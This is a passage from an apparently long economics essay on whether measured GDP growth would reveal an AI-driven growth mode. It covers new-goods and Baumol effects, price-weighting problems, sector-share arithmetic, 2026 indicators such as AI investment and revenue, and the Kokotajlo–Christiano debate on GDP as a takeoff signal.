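No real economy does this, because shoppers would have to keep buying more of whatever costs most. A reader of the post also points out that traders could profit by storing goods while they were cheap, which would smooth out the price swings. But Trammell says in an interview with Epoch AI that without his conditions, two histories that begin and end identically can differ by any amount in measured growth. He concludes that real GDP "is not a quantity". His interviewer, Anson Ho, replies that physicists call work a quantity even though it also depends on the path.

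This matters in practice for dating eras. The growth rate in a given year is still well defined, so the growth-rate rule still works. But a count of doublings over centuries, like the one Hanson uses to predict the next transition, depends partly on the order in which inventions arrived.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell's main example needs no odd behaviour by shoppers. An economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Once there are more than a few performances, their number grows by 1% a year. People get only so much out of either good, and the utility from a quantity *c* of one of them is:

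u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1 − θ)/(1 − θ), with θ above 1

Here *ū* is the ceiling that utility approaches, and *c̄* is a constant that makes the utility of having none of a good equal to zero. Food quickly becomes so plentiful that an extra meal adds very little utility. Quartets stay scarce, and their relative price rises. When both quantities are large, spending on food shrinks relative to spending on quartets by (θ − 1) × (5% − 1%) a year, which is 4% if θ is 2. With that value, fifty years after the two goods have equal shares of spending, food takes 12% and output grows by 1.5% a year. Growth eventually approaches 1%.

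The invention makes everyone better off, since they have just as much food as they would have had without it, and music too. But the doubling time of output lengthens from 14 years to 70. A historian with perfect data who applied the growth-rate rule would conclude that a fast growth mode had ended soon after the invention.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, plot both histories and find that real GDP is eventually higher in the world without quartets, and that the gap grows without limit. If the musicians later stopped playing, real GDP would fall further, even though people would then have exactly what they would have had if nobody had invented the quartet.

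This is hard to reconcile with the fact that countries with higher GDP are nearly always better places to live. Trammell answers that comparing countries is different from comparing possible futures. Suppose the first good grows by 5% a year, the second by 5/2%, the third by 5/3% and so on, and only the number of goods people will invent is uncertain. More inventions would always mean better lives and slower growth. Yet at any one time richer countries would have more of everything, and within a single history later centuries would have both higher output and better lives. The familiar correlations between output and quality of life would hold, but they would not show which possible future was best.

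He gives two reasons why new goods might really grow slowly. A fixed number of researchers must spread their efforts over more products, and producers who learn by doing learn slowly while they make only a few units. Neither effect has to hold, and some recent inventions, such as semiconductors, have grown far faster than older goods.

### Every good explodes and growth stays constant

In the quartet example, the new good holds growth down because it grows slowly. Trammell also has a model in which the production of every good accelerates to infinity while measured growth never changes.

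The goods form an endless sequence, and each becomes free at its own date. When a good is *i* units of time from that date, a worker can produce 1/*i* units of it, so productivity grows without limit as the date approaches. Consuming *x* units of a good gives utility 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1. Trammell sets the budget so that people buy only goods that are less than one unit of time from becoming free, and they buy −log(*i*) of each. The table follows one good through that period. Its weight is the spending on it relative to average spending on the goods people pay for.

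| Time until free | Quantity bought | Weight in spending | Growth rate | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.379 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.89 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.921 | 4.34 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.184 | 21.7 | 4 |

A good's weight rises and then falls as people get enough of it. As its production explodes, its price falls so fast that its contribution to growth stays the same. Output therefore grows at a constant 400% per unit of time. This figure means little because the unit is arbitrary. If goods took 200 years to go from first purchase to free, growth would be 2% a year.

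Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but people now spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He cites research by James Bessen in which several categories of goods took up a growing and then a shrinking share of spending as they became abundant. He tentatively guesses that something similar helps explain why growth at the frontier has been so steady since the demographic transition. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023) develops a related theory in which a constant number of new goods appears each year. Horii writes in a 2024 abstract that measured growth can then be positive without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of what people consume. If either is right, the steady 2% annual growth that makes frontier output per person the clearest growth mode is partly a product of how statisticians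 add goods together.

The model is weaker evidence that output would fail to show a *change* of mode. Only the production of individual goods speeds up in the model, and each good follows the same course as the one before. If machines made the whole sequence run twice as fast, measured growth would double. Real output doesn't show an acceleration only if the mix of goods changes at the same time, as it does when the quartet arrives.

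### Measurement gaps and Baumol's effect

People have long complained that GDP leaves out things such as meals cooked at home, better weather and most of the value of free software. Trammell treats these as ordinary measurement gaps that better data could in principle fill. The GDP-B project (the B stands for benefits), led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, surveys people about how much they would have to be paid to give up a product such as a free app. DeLong's allowance for new goods was a much rougher attempt at a similar correction.

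A perfect survey would solve the usual problem with new goods if everyone had the same homothetic preferences, but it wouldn't help with the quartets. In that example, growth falls even though the quartets start out so scarce that they have almost no weight and statisticians record every price and quantity correctly.

There is some evidence that income-dependent spending matters in practice. Jaravel and Lashkari correct American consumption growth for it and find a "sizable correction" for the decades after the war. Trammell and Jones avoid adding up goods at all. They start from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, scaled up to one whole life. People who will give up more money to stay alive must either have more to live for or value money less. Interest rates help to separate the two:

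growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate

By this measure, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with about a doubling by conventional methods. But if the right interest rate is four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half. The baseline series is also far too erratic to date an era, growing by 10.1% a year in the 1940s, 1.1% in the 1950s and 7.4% in the 1960s, and shrinking slightly after 1980.

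The quartet example closely resembles an older idea, Baumol's effect, named after the economist William Baumol. When productivity rises quickly in some sectors and slowly in others, the slow sectors become relatively expensive and come to dominate spending, which slows overall growth. Economists who apply this to AI usually assume that some work will remain for humans alone. Trammell and Jones present the quartets as a case of Baumol's effect, but Trammell adds that the effect can occur even after machines have taken over all work. The same technology that automates every existing job may also make possible new goods that even machines are slow to produce. Measured growth therefore may not explode even if every job can be automated.

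### Would a jump in AI show up?

Wentworth had reached a similar conclusion by a simpler route in 2021. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, he asked why American real GDP had risen only about sixfold since 1960, when the electronics on his desk would have been extremely expensive or impossible to make then. He explained that statisticians value past output at recent prices. Because transistors are now almost free, those made in 1960 add almost nothing to that year's real GDP, and measured growth mostly reflects goods that technology has changed least, such as housing. He inferred that GDP would still look smooth after a massive jump in AI, because some goods, such as old master paintings, would remain expensive.

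His example has two goods, apples and brass. People buy three units of each at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass tenfold, and people buy 15 units of it. At the old prices output triples, from $6 to $18. At the new prices it rises only 1.36-fold, from $3.30 to $4.50.

In a comment on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, a reader called Bethel objected that nearly all rich countries now use chain-weighting. Wentworth had mentioned chaining but thought it made little difference over long periods. It makes a large difference in the brass example. The geometric mean of 3 and 1.36 is 2.02, so chain-weighted output would double in a single year rather than grow smoothly. If brass had started with 1% of spending instead of half, however, output would have risen by only 2.2%, an ordinary year's growth. In either case, growth would return to normal the year after, so a growth-rate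 rule that requires a lasting departure would treat even the doubling as a one-off.

Another reader, Ege Erdil, argued that GDP should leave out some revolutions. Wine made in 2058 can't be bought today at any price and will sell for a few dollars in 2058, but this fall in price from infinity will hardly matter. Prices reflect what one more unit is worth to people, so they are the correct weights for small changes. If people always spend a fixed share of their income on each good, which economists call Cobb–Douglas preferences, chain-weighted output tracks utility perfectly however cheap some goods become. If demand for a good is elastic enough, meaning that people buy far more as the price falls, a revolution in making it would dominate growth.

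Wentworth replied that he was not using GDP to measure well-being, but arguing that its curve looks much the same with or without a revolution, at least where prices fall by more than consumption rises. By adding that condition, he concedes most of Erdil's point. The same condition determines whether the weight of computers in GDP falls relative to that of oranges. Whether a jump in AI would show up in GDP therefore depends on how much demand grows for whatever AI makes cheaper, and on how much people were spending on it beforehand.

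### Why fixed prices don't help

If changing weights cause the problem, one remedy is to value everything at the prices of a single base year. An economy that returns to its starting point then always returns to its starting output. Wentworth suggests that GDP at 1960 prices is roughly the right guide to how strange the present would look to someone from 1960.

But the answer depends enormously on the base year. Whelan calculates American growth in 1998 at the prices of four different years:

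| Base year | Growth in 1998 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% | 16 years |
| 1990 | 6.5% | 11 years |
| 1980 | 18.8% | 4 years |
| 1970 | 37.4% | 2 years |

A new growth mode appears in the 1990s if output is valued at 1970 prices but not if it is valued at 1995 prices, mostly because of computers. The goods whose output grows fastest tend to be those whose prices fall, so old prices give them too much weight. America's Bureau of Economic Analysis calls this substitution bias.

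Valuing goods at old prices also exaggerates how much people gain from them. Another of Wentworth's readers pointed out that most people would gladly swap a phone for a house, so a phone can't be worth a hundred houses to them. Wentworth answered that a rich person in 1960 might have paid that much for the first phone. Even if so, nobody would have paid it for the millionth, and base-year pricing values every phone at the price of the first. Many new goods also had no price in the base year.

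Trammell objects that fixed price weights can make a trivial change look like explosive growth. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output measured at last year's prices would soar, although the world would only have gained a lot of free orange juice. Chain-weighting handles the orange juice case sensibly but the quartets case badly, and fixed prices do the reverse.

### Machines that build machines

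Trammell nevertheless thinks there is a powerful case for expecting measured growth to explode. Suppose *K* robots can make everything, including more robots, and each can build *A* robots a year. Output is then *A* × *K*. If people invest a share *s* of it in new robots:

growth rate of output = s × A

If each robot builds one copy of itself a year and a fifth of output is invested, the economy grows by 20% a year without any new technology. If technology raises *A*, the number of copies per robot per year, growth accelerates. Trammell illustrates how high *A* might go with octopuses, some of which can have 250,000 young in a year. At that rate, investing a fifth of output would make the economy 50,000 times larger each year. This growth rate is six orders of magnitude above today's, but it amounts to about 16 doublings a year, or one every three weeks, which is not far from Hanson's forecast.

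A second argument is that machines working 100 times as fast as people could fit a thousand years of economic history into ten. Trammell considers both arguments strong but not conclusive. Some inventions need many steps in sequence, and machines might change the direction of technology as well as its speed. The robot calculation also assumes homothetic preferences, although he notes that dropping this assumption could make growth either faster or slower.

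His odds come in two parts. He puts the chance at about one in three that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or human company, permanently holds growth to no more than ten times its present rate. (Banning the rental of beaches would make output explode again, he remarks, without making anyone better off.) Otherwise, he expects full automation, and gives a one in four chance that growth still peaks at no more than ten times today's rate. Together:

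⅓ + (¼ × ⅔) = ½

His median forecast is that growth will peak at about ten times today's rate, or roughly 30% a year, while his central case for full automation alone is a million to ten million times. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also gives about even odds, but of a different event: widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100. It finds that critics who expect fixed resources to limit growth have not shown convincingly how tight that limit would be.

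Growth of 30% a year would double output every two years and eight months, so even Trammell's median forecast would clearly count as a new mode under the growth-rate rule. Real output would fail to show the change only in his less likely cases, such as the one in which growth falls below today's rate. More plausibly, it would show the change late. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell said it would be "pretty weird" for new goods to hold growth near its current level indefinitely, but that measured growth might stay unremarkable for a while after the world began to look very different.

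## Which quantity an AI-driven mode would move first

Output could also be slow to show a new growth mode for a simpler reason, which has nothing to do with prices or preferences. Faster growth has to start somewhere, and if it starts in a small part of the economy, a world total will barely change at first. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. A new growth mode begins in a small sector that already grows at the new pace.
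2. For an AI-driven mode, that sector consists of computing and of research into better chips and software.
3. A total speeds up noticeably only when the fast sector makes up a sizeable share of it.

If these hold, computing should speed up first. Investment and electricity use should follow, because more computing takes more data centres and more power. Gross world product (GWP) and output per person should speed up once the computing sector is large. Human population growth should speed up last, if at all, because cheaper computing gives people no obvious reason to have more children.

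Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, describe a similar sequence for technologies with uses throughout the economy. The technology first gets better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity rises measurably only after that.

A small sector barely affects a total, which is simple arithmetic. The claim that new modes start in small sectors generalises from two past cases, and the claim about which sector AI will start in is a forecast.

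### A sector that doubles every year

A made-up economy shows how long the wait could be. Most of it grows by 3% a year, but one sector doubles every year, which is a continuous growth rate of 69%. If *s* is the fast sector's share of output, then:

growth of output = 3% × (1 − s) + 69% × s

Growth reaches 6%, twice its old rate, when the AI-driven sector's share of output, *s*, is about 4.5%. A sector that starts at 0.1% of output takes nearly six years to reach that share.

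| Years since the sector was 0.1% | Sector's share | Growth of output (% a year) | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1 | 23 years |
| 2 | 0.4% | 3.2 | 21 years |
| 4 | 1.4% | 3.9 | 18 years |
| 6 | 5% | 6.4 | 11 years |
| 8 | 17% | 14 | 5 years |
| 10 | 43% | 32 | 2 years |

In the first four years, growth rises by less than one percentage point, which is well within its normal fluctuations. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the United States economy grew at an annual rate of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. After the fourth year the change is fast, and the sector overtakes the rest of the economy soon after year 10.

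The wait depends heavily on how fast the sector grows. If the sector doubled every two years instead, growth in total output would take nearly 15 years to reach 6%, and the sector would by then make up more than 9% of output. The example also assumes that the sector keeps growing at the same rate and neither helps nor hinders the rest of the economy.

### Scientific journals as a precedent

Hanson's example of scientific journals supports the first premise. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, but GWP did not grow that fast until 1950–1973. Between 1750 and 1950, the number of journals doubled about 13 times, a 10,000-fold increase.

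Farming may have started the same way. Hanson notes that populations living on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before his farming transition, which he dates to around 5000 BC.

The journals are weaker evidence than they look, because other measures of science grew at other speeds. The number of "important" discoveries doubled every 20 years, a 1,000-fold increase over two centuries, while the number of American engineers doubled every 10, a million-fold increase over the same span. With so many series to choose from, one is likely to match the later growth of output, and Hanson says the match only weakly suggests a link.

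The precedent, in which output followed after 13 doublings, doesn't provide a timetable either. Electronic computing has doubled about every 18 months since the 1940s, so it had doubled about 13 times by the mid-1960s without transforming the world economy.

### What would count as a change in computing

Computing has grown quickly for 80 years without speeding up output growth, so its growth alone can't signal a new mode. A change in its growth rate is more informative, and that rate has risen. The total capacity of installed AI chips now doubles every seven to nine months, about twice as fast as that of general-purpose computers did before 2007.

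By Epoch AI's figures, however, rising spending accounts for roughly two-thirds of that growth, and spending can't grow faster than world output for long. Growth funded by outside investment also differs from growth driven by a sector's own products.

If chip performance per dollar improved faster than before, that would be better evidence of a new mode, because it would suggest that AI was speeding up hardware research. There is little sign of this yet. Soto and colleagues describe the steep fall in the cost of AI chips as following a longer-running trend. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory chips have become more expensive as demand outstrips supply.

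A steady fall in the human work needed to make computers would be equally telling. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes a measure of this, the network-adjusted private capital share. This is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to the owners of machines and other capital, rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be reproducing themselves without human labour, as in Trammell's model of robots that build robots. For electronics, the share was flat or falling slightly in July 2026. So although computing has sped up, people still do as much of the work of expanding it as before.

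Research is harder to track because it has no natural unit. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to speed up research and development in general, and cite the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. A result like that would show AI can do important research, but it can't be plotted as a growth rate.

### Investment is part of output

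The expected order has investment speeding up before output, but investment is one of the things that output consists of:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

A data centre therefore adds to GDP during construction, before any model runs in it. Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, so all the investment counts. If spending on AI chips and data centres reaches $1 trillion in 2026 after rising by 70%, the increase is about $400 billion, or a little under 0.4% of GWP. That would be about a seventh of the 2.5% growth the United Nations forecasts for that year. The contribution is probably smaller, because part of the increase reflects higher prices and some of the money would otherwise have gone into other investment.

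Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI-related spending added about 0.73 percentage points to GDP growth of 2.1% in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). It would have added more, but net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points.

Growth then jumped to 4.3% in the third quarter, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists faster investment as a main reason. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. Most of the chips come from abroad, so this investment also raises output in the countries that make them.

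American growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), so one quarter at 4.3% isn't remarkable. Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI investment stayed at $1 trillion a year, it would add nothing to growth, although the stock of chips would keep expanding. A lasting rise in growth would have to come from what people do with the chips, so growth in the rest of the economy is a better test of a new mode.

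### Weak links between computing and output

The hypothetical economy with a sector that doubles every year assumes that total output is the sum of its two parts. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) instead model production as many tasks that are all necessary, so the least productive ones, which they call weak links, hold back the rest.

A simplified version has one group of tasks for machines and another for people. How well more of one makes up for less of the other depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is ½, output *Y* is given by:

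1/Y = α/M + (1 − α)/H

Here *M* is the amount of work that machines do, *H* is the amount that people do, and *α* is the weight of the machines' tasks. Suppose *α* is 20%, and *M*, *H* and output *Y* all start at 1. A tenfold increase in machine work then raises output by 22%, and an unlimited increase raises it by only 25%. For output to rise further, machines have to take over some of the people's tasks.

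Jones and Tonetti find this pattern in American history. They calculate that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, nearly all growth in business productivity through 2023 would have disappeared, even if machines had improved as quickly as they did. The gains came from shifting tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least five percentage points a year faster.

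Their simulations of the future show growth accelerating very slowly, eventually to at least 5% a year. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been with constant growth, and 19% higher in 2060. That is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year in the first 20 years and 0.7 in the next 20. A historian using the growth-rate rule would have trouble detecting the increase in the first 20 years.

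The path of income over the next 75 years hardly depends on whether machines can eventually do everything. In one version they can, and income becomes infinite in finite time. In another, people always keep a few tasks, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at them.

These numbers are from an early draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that they are likely to change. The main weakness is that the estimates of how fast automation has progressed come from asking ChatGPT. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a later paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), gives scenarios with a much wider range. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and the economy grows by 15% a year, which would double it in five years.

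In that extreme case, output would be growing at an unprecedented rate before 2032, the middle estimate for when machine computing overtakes human brains. Weak links therefore lengthen the delay between computing and output but don't reverse their order. How much they lengthen it depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

Software is a good place to look for weak links because programmers widely use AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, and counted commits, which are saved changes to code. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

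The effect shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, developers started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total downloads did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, even lower than the ½ in the simplified example. At that elasticity, if AI's tasks had half the weight in production, unlimited AI work would raise output by only 26%. But the estimate describes how programmers worked with the tools they had. The elasticity would matter less if agents also took over testing, reviewing and deciding what to build.

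The history of science has a similar pattern. Important discoveries doubled more slowly than journals, so after two centuries journals had multiplied ten times as much. A series that counts activity, such as code or papers, can show a change early, but it exaggerates how much output will eventually grow.

### Counting AI workers as people

Population comes last in the expected order only if it counts humans alone. Kremer used population to explain growth because each additional person might invent something that everyone else can use. An AI system that does research has the same effect, so there is a good case for counting it in the population.

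AI workers could also restore the feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. In Davidson's account, the demographic transition broke this loop. With AI, extra output can pay for extra chips, which can run more workers.

If Li and Bye's 33 million to 170 million agents grew 2.5-fold in a year, the world would gain between 50 million and 255 million agents, compared with about 70 million people. The combined population of people and agents would grow by 1.4% to 3.8% that year. Human population growth peaked at just over 2%, so growth in the combined population could set a record before output showed any change.

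This is the series for brains and machines in different units, and it has the same weakness. The size of the population depends on which model counts as a worker, and users can start or stop an agent at will.

Counting AI workers as people would change output per person as well. In Trammell's robot economy, each robot produces the same amount unless technology improves, so output grows only as fast as the number of robots. If robots count as people, output per person stays constant while total output grows rapidly. An AI-driven mode would then look like farming, with nearly all growth going into a larger population.

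### What the indicators showed in 2026

In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether growth was approaching a "singularity", meaning a point after which improvements in information technology and AI make it rise ever faster. He proposed six signs to look for:

- capital can easily replace labour
- productivity growth is rising
- capital's share of income is rising
- the amount of capital per unit of output is rising
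- information technology's share of capital is rising
- more productivity growth is missing from the official accounts

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a Transformation Tracker based partly on his tests for one. The tracker leaves out the ease of replacing labour and unrecorded productivity growth, because up-to-date estimates are hard to get. It also leaves out capital per unit of output because that ratio could move either way. It may rise while companies build up machines that don't yet produce much, then fall once each machine produces more.

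The tracker adds measures such as interest rates and energy use, for a total of 12. These are its ratings from 1 July 2026.

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | growth of output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and primary energy use; capital's share along the supply chain, for electronics and for the highest industry |
| Mild | real interest rates; growth of electricity generation; information equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D |
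| Strong | capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |

(Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain.)

The ratings appear to fit the expected order, with investment in information technology ahead of output, but they depend on how the test works. For each indicator, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how much the indicator normally fluctuates around it. It then simulates thousands of paths after 2019, assuming that the indicator stays near its 2010 trend value. An actual average over the past year that is higher than 95% of the simulated ones counts as strong evidence of a transformation, one higher than 80% as mild evidence, and one in the lowest fifth as evidence against it.

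Because the simulations hold the trend flat from 2010, an indicator that has risen steadily for decades can score highly without speeding up. The lab does this deliberately, since it regards a persistent trend as evidence too. Both indicators with strong ratings continued to rise as before. They are consistent with a slow shift towards capital and software, but neither would mark a new era under the growth-rate rule.

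If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, two or three of the 12 should still have scored mild or strong by chance. Six scored that high, and none counted as evidence against. That is more than chance alone would suggest, but several indicators overlap, and the flat trend makes high scores easier to reach. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

Electricity use should respond to AI before total energy use does, because data centres account for a larger share of electricity than of energy as a whole. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and that their use had been growing by about 12% a year. At that rate, they add less than 0.2 percentage points to the annual growth of world electricity use. Even 30% annual growth would add only about half a point. The tracker's mild rating for electricity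 and neutral rating for energy are therefore about what we would expect from this argument, but a rise this small could easily have other causes.

AI companies' revenue is a more direct measure of the new sector. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now make up a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026).

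Together, the two companies were earning about $108 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of GWP, the same share at which the fast sector starts in the made-up economy. If their revenue doubled every year from now on, world growth would reach 6% in about 2032. Their revenue grew more than fivefold over the past year, and at that pace world growth would reach 6% within two years. However, Anthropic's growth is already slowing, and revenue overstates a company's contribution to output because it includes payments to suppliers of chips and power.

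The size of the sector also depends on what is counted. Investment in chips and data centres is nearly ten times the two companies' revenue. Companies are building well ahead of sales, so Soto and colleagues describe the American economy as being in a "buildout phase".

Productivity has not yet followed. Soto and colleagues find that it grows faster in the industries where AI could affect the most work, such as finance and information, but that the gap between these and other industries has been much the same for years. They would take a widening gap as an early sign of a broader change. American productivity growth has picked up recently, but Carollo and colleagues attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

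### Whether to wait for output

Output would be a late sign of an AI-driven era. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that growth could speed up too late to matter, after a "point of no return" when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Both would be effects of more capable AI, but they may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. He compared forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from the world's temperature.

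Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return could come first. AI can speed up the whole economy only if it is cheaper than the workers it replaces and companies design new products and build factories. A single system that costs $1 million a day to run could be far too expensive for that but still worth the price to a political faction. Governments might also keep their best systems for themselves. Others add that regulation could keep AI out of large industries. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* gives housing and medicine as examples, and asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists.

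His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while GWP seemed to be on the same path as in antiquity. The example works better for output per person than for GWP. On Maddison's figures, GWP was already growing twice as fast after 1500 as before, perhaps partly because the conquest spread American crops. World output per person, however, showed no acceleration until 1820.

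Paul Christiano has defended using output to measure how suddenly AI will change the world. He calls the change slow if gross world product doubles within four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within one year (100%). He argues that before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to transform the world, somebody will build a slightly weaker one that is also enormously valuable. People would put it to use, so output would rise before the more powerful AI arrived.

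The argument is strongest if AI improves gradually and companies are free to sell it. Output also covers every use that people pay for, so nobody has to guess in advance which ability will matter. Kokotajlo accepts that events could unfold as Christiano expects, but describes how output could lag behind AI progress. If new technology takes years to spread, GWP growth might go straight from 3% to 300% a year, even though AI had been improving gradually and visibly.

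Dating an era and warning of a decisive event are partly different problems. Growth modes are about how fast a quantity grows, so a decisive political event doesn't start a new one, just as the conquest of Mexico didn't start the industrial era. Output can therefore be a reasonable way to date the era afterwards but a poor source of warning. Anyone who needs a warning would do better to watch the cost of computing, how much human work goes into making chips, and how much AI research AI can do by itself.
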